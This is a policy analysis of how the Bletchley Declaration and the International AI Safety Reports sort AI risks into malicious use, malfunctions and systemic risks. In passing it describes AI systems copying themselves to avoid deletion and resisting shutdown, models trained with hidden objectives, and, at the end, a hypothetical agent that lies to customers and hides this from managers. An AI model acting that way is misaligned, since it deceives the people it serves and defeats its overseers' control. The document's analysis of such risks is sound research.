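Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and wanted the agreed approach to fit its own legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks, advanced systems and loss of control. The freedom to classify risks under "applicable legal frameworks" served the second aim, though it would have served most other governments too. Given its interest in loss of control, the Commission is unlikely to have pushed to weaken the wording on that risk.

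China's position is harder to establish. Schneider introduces *Matt Clifford*, an interview with the British negotiator, by promising "surprising commonalities in China's perspectives on AI safety". Mowshowitz reproduces remarks by Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended the summit. She found the Chinese approach pragmatic and less theoretical than Western conversations about loss of control. Such a preference might explain why the sentence about AI systems seeking influence disappeared. But a sceptical Western government could also have asked for the deletion, or the British could have made it themselves to avoid an argument.

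Participants' accounts do not settle the question. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, describes disagreement over how broad the agenda should be. Some delegates stressed bias, disinformation and job losses, while others cared most about whether developing countries would share in the benefits. Cuéllar does not attribute any of these views to a particular country, although he chaired one of the roundtables and led the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised the British on parts of the summit.

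British officials had already limited the discussion in September, before the negotiations, when they wrote of misuse "by non-state actors". CSIS observed that the talks on cybersecurity seemed to cover only such attackers, although many people in Washington worried about the Chinese state. An argument between rivals would have been out of place after the effort to include China. The Declaration doesn't specify who might misuse AI and doesn't mention military uses, even though Cuéllar noticed relative agreement that the spread of lethal autonomous weapons called for care.

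### What delegates discussed but did not agree

Delegates spent part of 1 November in four roundtables on risks and four on what to do about them. The UK government, as host, discussed the points with the session chairs and published short summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the same day. The summaries are good evidence that somebody raised a point, but they do not commit any country to it.

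| Roundtable | A point from the summary | Nearest wording in the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-4 and its equivalents already make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people | "potential intentional misuse" |
| Unpredictable advances | Nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it is out | Capabilities are "hard to predict" |
| Loss of control | A pause in some aspects of frontier development may be suitable | "unintended issues of control" |
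| Integration into society | Known frontier AI is an "existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality | AI poses "significant risks", including in daily life |

Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. According to the summary, current models are relatively easy to control and pose no existential risk, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight. But there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. CSIS quoted only the reassuring remarks about current systems, which made the delegates sound more dismissive than they were.

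The summaries use "existential" for a threat to humanity in Teo's session and for a threat to democracy and rights in the session on society. In its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published on 2 November, the UK government dropped the second use and instead reported suggestions that social risks might pose an "urgent threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

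The possible pause disappeared just as quickly. It is not among the eight "more ambitious" topics that the same document lists for future sessions. Those topics include a presumption that some models are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise, government testing early in training, and a legal basis for voluntary commitments.

### Too narrow or too weak

Critics attacked the summit's scope before the Declaration was published. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and several trade union federations, signed an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes it at length. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of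 people, such as those fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender according to their postcode. They also objected that the summit included the companies building frontier systems but left out most of the people affected.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar argument on 1 November at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that some threats could endanger humanity's existence and called them profound, giving cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. She did not mention loss of control. She then asked whether losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm was not also "existential" for an old man. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that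 she spoke away from the summit to get more press attention, and that officials on both sides denied any tension.

Harris's definition was close to Britain's own. In September, the UK government had defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating many types of harm, whether to individuals or to the whole world. The dispute was therefore about how ministers should spend their two days. Sunak responded, according to Computer Weekly, that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks at present, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. The government added in its Chair's Summary that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. This is true of policy in general, but less so of a short meeting whose agreed agenda covered only frontier risk.

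The complaint about the guest list was partly right. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, represented civil society at the summit. In her *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she warned leaders about the dominance of "a handful of private actors". But most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met separately at the British Library, according to CSIS. It is unclear whether such pressure produced the Declaration's paragraph on everyday harms. The published extracts from the draft do not include that paragraph, but they are incomplete, and the letter came five days after the deadline for the wording.

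Other critics thought the text too weak on extinction. Sunak had been blunter than the Declaration on 26 October, when he quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). In his closing *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he still spoke of "losing control of AI completely", but not of extinction. Mowshowitz records that the campaign group Control AI complained about both the speech and the Declaration. He also reproduces a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, who believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They named reckless competition and systems that escape human control, neither of which the Declaration mentions. Prominent Chinese researchers evidently accepted such language,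 though they were not speaking for their government.

Defenders replied that getting so many governments to agree was an achievement in itself. Mowshowitz was disappointed by the omission but thought the frontier paragraph was about as good as anyone could reasonably have expected. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's taskforce, called it a breakthrough that 28 countries and the EU now agreed that AI "poses significant risks". That phrase is a poor example of a breakthrough, since it comes from the opening of the paragraph on everyday harms.

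A stronger defence is that experts disagreed about extinction, but governments could have mentioned the possibility without asserting that it was likely. The summary of Teo's roundtable did so, as the British government's own scientists had in Annex A a week earlier.

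## The International AI Safety Report and its three categories

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. It also provided a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute and agreed to continue until the project had a permanent international home. The Interim Report of 2024 and the 2025 and 2026 Reports all sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. General-purpose AI replaces "frontier AI" as the subject, although the reports concentrate on the most advanced systems.

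### Who could change the text

When the UK government announced the project's guiding principles, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one inspiration. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the rules that the UK government published give the Chair of the AI report, Bengio, "ultimate responsibility" and "final decision-making authority". The same rules bar the reports from recommending policies.

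The writing group drafts the text. It had 16 members for the Interim Report and 29 for the 2025 Report, counting the lead writer, Daniel Privitera. The Interim Report, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), states that the independent experts, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives the same assurance. Since the Chair can overrule the writers, their discretion must mean freedom from governments. Bengio also used his position as Chair to add a personal note about o3, an OpenAI model whose test results came out after the writing period ended. He warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since his colleagues assessed the risks.

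Thirty governments, the EU and the UN nominated the advisory panel for the Interim Report, and the OECD joined them for the 2025 Report. Some nominees were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and others were academics. Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for commenting on the full draft. The panel therefore influenced which topics the report covered, but could only advise on the text. For the 2026 Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". They list nominees from 29 countries, all of the previous year's 30 except the United States. The UK government also expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries after publication, according to its *International AI Safety Report* notice on membership.

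Senior advisers, mostly well-known professors, also comment on the draft. Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest, though Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. The 2025 Report had reviewers from 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from 19 civil society groups. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026. By then, outside specialists read early drafts of the sections, and the panel, advisers, companies and civil society groups read a consolidated draft. The writers took up their comments "where appropriate".

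None of these reviewers had a veto, so a government could not remove a sentence the way negotiators had removed the Declaration's line about AI systems seeking influence. It could still persuade the writers to remove one, and the published volumes do not include the reviewers' comments.

Several contributors had written catalogues of AI risks or related works:

- Mantas Mazeika, second author of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, belonged to the writing group for the Interim and 2025 Reports.
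- Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2023 taxonomy of large-scale risks with Andrew Critch, was a senior adviser on all three editions.
- Paul Christiano was a senior adviser on the Interim Report until he joined the US AI Safety Institute.
- Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had distinguished "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones, joined the writing group for the 2026 Report.
- Ben Bucknall, co-author of one of the three works that Annex A cited for its pathways, led a chapter of the 2026 Report.
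- Dan Hendrycks received special thanks in the Interim Report and was an informal reviewer in 2026, as were Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe.

### Evidence and disagreement

The 2025 Report considers evidence published before 5 December 2024. It doesn't require peer review, because the field moves too quickly, but it commits to citing only "high-quality" sources. Bengio lists six indicators of quality: a source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods, admits their limitations and has influenced other scientists. A source can lack one of these and still qualify. The indicator of influence favours well-known catalogues over a new route that few people have noticed. Asterisks in the reference list mark works such as the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, apparently to show readers that companies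 wrote them.

The Interim Report does not treat every risk it lists as serious today. In it, Bengio defines a risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can qualify. To give a comprehensive overview, the chapter on malicious use even includes some risks that the evidence suggests "may currently not be serious risks at all".

Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report usually gives the range of opinion. Some experts, for example, consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. This is fair to each group, but it doesn't tell policymakers how many experts hold each view or whose reasons are better. The report does criticise individual arguments, noting that some mathematical models of power-seeking wrongly assume that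 an AI system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way.

The Interim Report had a second way of handling disagreement. Bengio and the secretariat tried to get the panel to agree on a near-final draft, and any member who still objected could have the objection printed at the back under "Differing views". Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. Neither later edition has such a section, although Bengio and the other contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Perhaps nobody asked for one, or perhaps the writers dealt with objections in the text.

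### A sorting rule in three questions

The Report's definitions of the three categories amount to three questions. The writers do not put them in order, but the definitions suggest one:

1. Did someone use AI in order to cause harm? If so, the risk is malicious use.
2. If not, did the AI system fail, or do something that its user did not intend? If so, it is a malfunction.
3. If neither, does the harm come from the widespread use of AI, beyond what any individual model can do? If so, it is a systemic risk.

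Suppose a fraudster uses software to clone a woman's voice, the software works as the fraudster wants, and he phones her father to ask for money. The answer to the first question is yes, so this is malicious use.

Only the third question applies to a freelance writer who loses work because clients now use a chatbot, since the clients mean no harm and the chatbot writes well enough. Bengio cites a study which found that ChatGPT reduced the monthly earnings of writers on an online labour platform by 5.2% within four months of its release, a fall that no single client caused.

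Suppose many hospitals rely on one AI model, and a bug makes it fail in all of them at once. This is a malfunction by the second question. But the International AI Safety Report lists it as a systemic risk, under market concentration and "single points of failure", because the scale of the damage depends on how many organisations use the same system.

A hypothetical example shows what the third category adds. Forty hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days, so an average of 0.4 hospitals have a failure each day, whether they share one model or use forty separate ones. If they use separate models that fail independently, five or more hospitals will fail on the same day about once in 20,000 days. If they share a model, all forty will fail together on one day in a hundred. Fixing bugs makes failures rarer either way, but only a greater variety of models stops the hospitals from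 failing together. An official who treated the case purely as a malfunction could easily overlook the need for that variety.

Privacy fits the rule even less well. Bengio describes personal data leaking from a model by accident, which is a malfunction, and people deliberately using AI to uncover private facts, which is malicious use. Both appear in one section under systemic risks. The three questions therefore describe the scheme's general logic but don't predict the category of every harm.

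### Where the scheme came from

The Interim Report's chapter on risks opens by defining "risk" and "cross-cutting risk factor", then goes straight to malicious use. The report cites no source for dividing risks into three categories. The 2025 Report's summary introduces the categories in one sentence, again without a source.

The report cites a source for its definition of "systemic risks" at the start of the section on them. The source, reference 636, is a 2024 web page on which the UK AI Safety Institute, which hosted the report's secretariat, invited applications for research grants. It is not Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, although the brief's subtitle describes it as a map of "Unreliability, Misuse and Systemic Risks". The citation is good evidence for the source of one definition, but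 it does not explain why there are three categories or where the other two came from. The Interim Report already used all three headings in May 2024.

Maham and Küspert's map is nevertheless very close to the Report's scheme, and came out ten months before the Interim Report. They wrote it for policymakers who were then negotiating the EU's AI Act, and divided nine risks equally among three categories:

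- Risks from unreliability are discrimination, false or private information in a model's answers, and accidents.
- Misuse risks are cybercrime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated misuse.
- Systemic risks are the concentration of economic power, the spread of a few developers' values, and disruption when society cannot adapt fast enough.

Maham and Küspert separate the categories for much the same reason that underlies the three questions. They argue that even if a model were entirely reliable, people could misuse it, and its rapid integration into society could still do harm. Eight of their nine risks have a close counterpart among the Report's headings. The exception is the spread of a few developers' values, which they call "ideological homogenization". The Report also has headings for the environment and copyright, which their map lacks. Some risks that appear in both are placed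 differently. Maham and Küspert treat privacy violations as a form of unreliability, and they discuss existential risk under accidents, whereas the Report has a separate entry for loss of control.

Both schemes resemble the older division into accidents, misuse and structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed in 2019. The first two categories match almost exactly, but the third has changed its meaning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "structure" for a perspective on causes, so the Uber crash could be both an accident and a structural failure. Maham and Küspert use "systemic" for a group of risks, such as inequality and job losses. They mention that competition can push companies to deploy unreliable models in their section on accidents, rather than with the systemic risks. The Report is closer to Maham and Küspert because it too defines the third category by the effects of AI's spread through society.

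The only evidence that the Report's writers borrowed from Maham and Küspert is the resemblance between the two schemes. The Report does not cite the brief as a source for its three headings, and neither Maham nor Küspert is among its contributors. Both documents use the phrases "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risks", which makes the resemblance more striking, but the EU's AI Act uses them too. The writers could also have adapted the older division by changing "accident" to "malfunction" and "structure" to "systemic".

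The evidence is better that the Interim Report took the term "cross-cutting risk factors" from the UK paper of October 2023. Its section on these factors divides them into technical and societal, the two kinds named in the UK paper's definition. Four of the UK paper's eight reviewers, Bengio, Christiano, McDermid and Narayanan, then worked on the Interim Report, and the UK government supplied its secretariat. The phrase is also unusual, and the two documents appeared only seven months apart, so an independent origin is unlikely.

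The three headings derive from the UK paper in different ways. The Report reclassified loss of control, which had its own heading in the UK paper, as one kind of malfunction, and moved bias from societal harms to malfunctions.

Only one of the *Overview*'s four headings, "malicious use", is also a heading in the Report, and Brundage and colleagues had used that phrase in 2018. Mazeika's work on both documents therefore doesn't show that the *Overview* shaped the Report's scheme. The 2025 Report cites the *Overview* (reference 602) as an example of research that describes the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It also cites Critch and Russell's taxonomy, among other works, for the claim that a severe loss of control could lead to human marginalisation or extinction.

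The Interim Report reproduces, with permission and a citation, a table that sorts AI products' failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. The writers gave no source for the division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, perhaps because they regarded it as common knowledge.

### The headings in three editions

The names of the three categories hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The entries under them changed a good deal.

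| Category | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
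| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No entry |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No entry |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No entry |
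| | Environment | Environment | No entry |
| | Privacy | Privacy | No entry |
| | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No entry |
| | No entry | No entry | Risks to human autonomy |
| Outside the three | Cross-cutting risk factors, technical and societal | Technical and societal challenges for risk management | Technical and institutional challenges |
| | No entry | Impact of open-weight models | Open-weight models |

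The Interim and 2025 Reports each have thirteen entries under the three categories, and the 2026 Report has eight. Most of the missing entries were dropped because the 2026 Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The heading "cross-cutting risk factors" lasted for only one edition. The 2025 Report discusses similar conditions in its chapter on risk management, as challenges that make managing risks harder. One is competitive pressure, which may lead companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had their own section in the 2025 chapter on risks, but they also moved to the risk management chapter a year later.

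### Criticism and replies

Seoighe's objections at the back of the Interim Report are the only ones the project itself published. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the Report's influence on policymakers. The Interim Report already stated that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. In the 2025 Report, Bengio moved this message up into the key findings, with the sentence "AI does not happen to us". The 2025 Report also acknowledges that the benefits of AI are vast but outside its scope. This explains the tone, but a long document about risks alone will probably still leave a gloomy impression.

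Seoighe also asked for the Interim Report to include more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the circulation of information, and he called its lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. He was more satisfied with the next edition. In *‘The stakes are high’*, a Silicon Republic article about that edition, he said that Ireland had raised human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had addressed the matter in later versions. The 2025 text does, for instance, connect job losses with the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His account shows that a panel member could get the text changed without having a veto. He also said that Susan Leavy, an Irish specialist in AI ethics, had joined the core writing group, although the list of contributors includes her among the senior advisers.

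In a closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio conceded that the short deadline meant some important issues were left out or covered only briefly, and that the writers should be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were. He also reconsidered the decision to consult so few outsiders. Companies had driven most of the recent progress and had produced research on risks that the writers cited, so he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. This gave the writers access to more knowledge, but it also let developers comment on assessments of their own products. In the 2025 Report, Bengio notes that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, and says independent evaluations are especially valuable.

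Maham and Küspert had admitted that the categories in their own version of the scheme are "not fully separable". A model that produces falsehoods by accident also helps people who want to spread them, and bias in training data can worsen inequality across a whole society. They offered their categories as a starting point for understanding the risks. The Report's categories can reasonably be defended in the same way, as long as nobody uses them to count risks or to divide responsibility among ministries.

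Other researchers have categorised the risks differently. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started from 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk with 50 contributing sources. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risks as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. Structural discrimination and loss of control both count as systemic risks under that definition, whereas the Report classed bias and loss of control as malfunctions.

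## Malicious use

Researchers never settled on one name for deliberate harm done with AI. Brundage and colleagues called it "malicious use", while Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it "misuse". Official reports have used both names, and the category they list first has also changed.

| Document | Label | Entries, in order |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper | Misuse | Dual-use science (biological and chemical weapons); cyberattacks; disinformation |
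| Declaration | Intentional misuse | No separate list; names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation |
| 2025 Report | Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks |
| 2026 Report | Malicious use, but "misuse" in the chapter's opening | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |

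Misuse is in principle a wider term than malicious use. A doctor who trusts a chatbot with a calculation it cannot do is misusing it, but without malice. The UK government's scientists put such cases in a separate category in Annex A, and the governments at Bletchley excluded them by writing "intentional" before "misuse". The UK government had already limited misuse to "bad actors" in its discussion paper, so the Report's change to "malicious use" renamed the category but left its scope much the same.

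The Declaration doesn't say which dangers count as misuse. Its concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology applies to issues of control as well as to misuse. It says that frontier AI may "amplify" disinformation, which implies that the problem already existed. In its press release, the UK government dropped that distinction and listed all three as causes of "particular concern".

### Fraud moves to the front

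The UK government's account of misuse began with weapons. It mentioned fake kidnappings and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, as examples of cyber harm in one sentence near the end of the part on cyberattacks. The footnote cites a news story about an American mother who received a call from her supposedly kidnapped daughter. The Interim Report gave such crimes their own heading and listed them first. The 2025 Report kept them first and covers fraud, blackmail, sabotaged reputations, bullying, and sexual images of adults and children.

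This moved the category away from Hendrycks and colleagues' version. Only two of their examples, bioterrorism and propaganda, have clear counterparts among the Report's four entries. The new first entry is closer to the work of Brundage and colleagues, who covered personalised phishing and faked video in 2018. But the Report also has no entry for the attacks they described with drone swarms and sabotaged cars, and Bengio places military uses of drones and robots outside the Report's scope.

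The chapter on risks therefore covers phone calls with cloned voices before it covers pathogens. Judging by the space given to each entry, the writers do not seem to have played down the catastrophic risks. In the 2025 Report, biological and chemical attacks take up nine of the 26 pages on malicious use, and fake content takes up five. In the 2026 Report, the figures are seven and five out of 26. The weapons entry is shorter than before but still longer than the entry on crime.

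Both editions discuss at length whether AI could help someone make a weapon, but neither estimates how many people the weapon might kill. In the earlier edition, Bengio reports that some experts think engineered diseases could be far worse than natural ones. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues soften this slightly. They write that some models can design pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents, but they do not discuss whether this could lead to a pandemic.

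### Whether documented crime makes the evidence firmer

In the 2025 Report's key findings, Bengio lists scams and abusive sexual images among the harms that are "already well established", but says evidence for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks is still "gradually emerging". Because the malicious use category covers both groups, it includes harms that people have already suffered, which a list of only future catastrophes would not.

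Even for these crimes, the evidence shows that they happen but not how often. Victims stay silent out of embarrassment, and banks do not like to disclose that they were fooled. Bengio cites a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfake videos (realistic fakes of real people) were pornographic. Bengio and colleagues repeat the figure in 2026 without a date, apparently from the same study, so one of the best-known numbers in the section predates ChatGPT. They also cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

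Evidence of fraud is also of little use for judging the risk from weapons. A fraudster needs only a telephone and can try repeatedly, while a would-be poisoner needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people a year lose money to AI-assisted fraud, and that each year there is a 0.1% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills ten million. The epidemic risk would amount to an average of 10,000 deaths a year. But in about 99 decades out of 100, a database of incidents would contain ten million frauds and no epidemic. Ranking the risks by number of documented cases would always put the epidemic last.

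Cyberattacks are the only entry where the two kinds of evidence overlap, because the skills used to break into a company's network could also be used to break into a power grid. In 2025, Bengio judged the risk "growing but currently limited". A year later, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. They cited a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people. They knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely on its own. They also could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, since better detection would also increase the number of attacks recorded.

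For weapons, the new evidence comes from tests and from companies' decisions:

- In 2024, OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". According to Bengio, the company had not tested how much the model would help novices.
- In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Bengio and colleagues are careful to describe this as a precaution. A failure to show that a model is safe is weaker evidence than a demonstration that it is dangerous.
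- Earlier trials that compared people using AI with people using only the internet had found little or no difference, although the samples were small and the models soon out of date. A more recent trial, on a stand-in for part of the process, found that AI without safeguards helped substantially.

Better trials are hard to run because testing the real task could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers study harmless substitutes instead. Governments also keep much of what they know secret. The evidence on weapons still became firmer between 2023 and 2026, but not because of the fraud cases.

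The entries also need different remedies, so a minister could not write one policy for all of them, though "malicious use" is a reasonable chapter heading. In one experiment, warning labels on faked videos raised the share of viewers who identified the fakes from 10.7% to 21.6%. Labels do not help a child in a faked picture whose classmates already know it is fake. They are also irrelevant to orders for synthetic DNA, which suppliers would have to screen.

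### Manipulation without a manipulator

The second entry under "malicious use" in the 2026 Report no longer fits that label very well. In 2025 it covered propagandists' influence on "public opinion". Bengio and colleagues widened it to "influence and manipulation" of any kind, including harm that nobody intends. Their examples include companion apps optimised to keep people engaged, which can foster dependence, and chatbots that flatter users and reinforce harmful beliefs. These are malfunctions or systemic risks by the Report's own sorting rule, and the Report discusses companion apps again under risks to human autonomy.

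They explain the wider scope by noting that hundreds of millions of people had started to talk to chatbots every week, and that research had shifted from mass propaganda to subtler influence in conversation. The evidence on propaganda had also stayed weak outside the laboratory. Bengio mentions a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight of which tried to measure its direct effects. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an experiment with almost 77,000 participants in which AI shifted people's views on policy by 12 percentage points. But only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated, and investigations by AI companies found little sign that people widely shared the output of covert campaigns.

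In 2023, the UK government had kept accidental falsehoods out of its misuse category.

### Who the malicious actors are

Except in the Declaration, which names nobody, the type of actor depends on the entry.

| Actor | UK paper | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Cyberattacks | Fake content, cyber offence | Criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks |
| Abusive partners and schoolchildren | Not under misuse | Fake content | Criminal activity |
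| Terrorists | Under loss of control only | Not under malicious use | Not under malicious use |
| States | Not named under misuse | Mainly cyber offence | Mainly cyberattacks |
| A developer's leaders | Not named | Not named | Not named, but see "tampering" below |

The chapters on weapons of mass destruction oddly leave out terrorists. Bengio instead sorts the people who might make such weapons by education. A novice typically has a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, and an expert has a doctorate or more, although some of the studies he cites use other definitions or none. Education is practical to use because an experiment can measure how much a model helps a biology graduate, but not how many biology graduates want to start an epidemic. Readers therefore learn a good deal about capability and almost nothing about motive, although the risk depends on both.

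The Report mentions states mostly as sponsors of hackers and does not name them. Bengio uses Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities, as an example without saying who made it. State weapons programmes appear mainly as historical examples, because several failed at mass production or delivery. British officials had limited the summit's discussion of misuse to "non-state actors", but the Report also covers states, at least on hacking. It could hardly have named culprits and kept the support of 30 governments, although its rules allowed it to name them.

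Of the possible malicious actors, the people who run AI companies are the hardest to find in these documents. In the UK paper, the government warns that employees might steal a model, which makes the company the victim. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a box on "tampering", or interfering with a system's development so that it behaves differently once in use. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, and some fear that an individual or small group could use this method to gain covert influence over very capable systems. Others expect security measures to be enough to prevent this, and nobody has established whether it would work in practice. Tampering ordered by an executive would fit the definition, but the box presents AI systems as "targets for attacks", which suggests an attacker from outside the company.

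This gap affects the remedies. Developers operate most of the safeguards the Report describes against malicious use, such as filtering requests, blocking accounts and limiting access to vetted customers. None of these would restrain the people who control them.

### Releasing an AI system on purpose

A person might also deliberately set an AI system against human control. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as malicious use, because somebody intends it. In the UK paper, the UK government put it under loss of control. There, an AI system might act to reduce human control for either of two reasons: a bad actor instructs it to, or it has goals that nobody intended. The footnotes give sources for three possible motives:

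- Someone might give a system the goal of preserving itself. The source is Yoshua Bengio's published answers on catastrophic risk and his testimony to the US Senate in July 2023.
- Terrorists might want to harm society or raise their profile. The source is the British counter-terrorism strategy.
- Some people believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. The sources include a talk by the computer scientist Richard Sutton called "AI Succession".

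The 2025 Report also places these motives under loss of control. There, Bengio quotes an unnamed "founding figure" of machine learning who wrote that "we should not resist succession", citing Hendrycks and colleagues' *Overview*. This is the strongest grade of evidence for a reclassification, because the Report cites the *Overview* for the same idea that it puts under a different heading. This placement also conflicts with the Report's definition of a malfunction as harm that the user did not intend.

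A good argument for the official choice is that once a system is copying itself and resisting shutdown, the people trying to stop it face the same problem whether a fanatic or a faulty training run started it. But alignment does not help prevent a deliberate release, because the danger is the fanatic's intention, which a system working as designed would faithfully carry out. Prevention would require keeping the most capable models away from such people, training the models to refuse, and stopping users from removing the refusals. The UK government also noted that if safeguards limit what a system can do, people who remove them may end up with more capable systems than responsible developers have.

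These jobs fall mostly to security teams, regulators and the police, who would look for them under malicious use. Listing the topic under loss of control brings it to alignment researchers, who have concentrated on systems that go wrong unintentionally. Bengio acknowledges that there has been "little work studying or designing safeguards against intentional loss of control", but he does not list this among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

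In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the topic in the same place and added a motive. People who grow attached to an AI system may want to free it from restrictions for ethical reasons. Such people need not be malicious, which is a point in favour of the official heading. But the remedies in that section, such as inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning, still target the AI system, not the person instructing it.

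## Loss of control as a kind of malfunction

The UK paper of October 2023 had loss of control as one of its three main headings, alongside societal harms and misuse. In the Interim Report of May 2024, Bengio moved it under malfunctions, third after faulty products and bias, and it stayed there in the 2025 Report. Neither edition's section on loss of control explains the move.

In between, the UK government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI white paper again described societal harms and misuse, but called the third group "autonomy risks". This name refers to a property of the AI system, whereas "loss of control" describes something that happens to people. It suits an AI agent that copies itself to another computer to avoid deletion. It is less suitable when a court follows a program's recommendations until no judge could decide a case without them, because the program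 never acts on its own. The Interim Report returned to "loss of control" three months later. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used "risks to human autonomy" for almost the reverse problem, in which people lose the ability to make their own informed choices.

### What counts as a malfunction

The 2025 edition of the Report lists unreliability first among malfunctions, which are harms that the user did not intend. Bengio gives the example of a system whose medical or legal advice contains falsehoods, and adds that misleading advertising may keep users from knowing the system's limits. Bias is second. Recent studies had found, for instance, that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to standard American English. Loss of control is third, and covers future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

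The order probably reflects the evidence, since Bengio counts unreliability and bias, but not loss of control, among the well-established harms. Although it comes third, loss of control takes up ten of the 22 pages on malfunctions, more than either unreliability or bias. In the 2026 Report, which dropped bias, loss of control takes up eight of the 13 pages.

Classing loss of control as a malfunction still changed what a reader would expect to find. The UK government had named its category after an outcome, which could have any cause, while "malfunction" implies that something in the machine has gone wrong.

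### Whether a system with the wrong goal is faulty

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to increase sales, and the agent learns to do this by lying skillfully to customers and hiding the lies from its managers. Has it malfunctioned?

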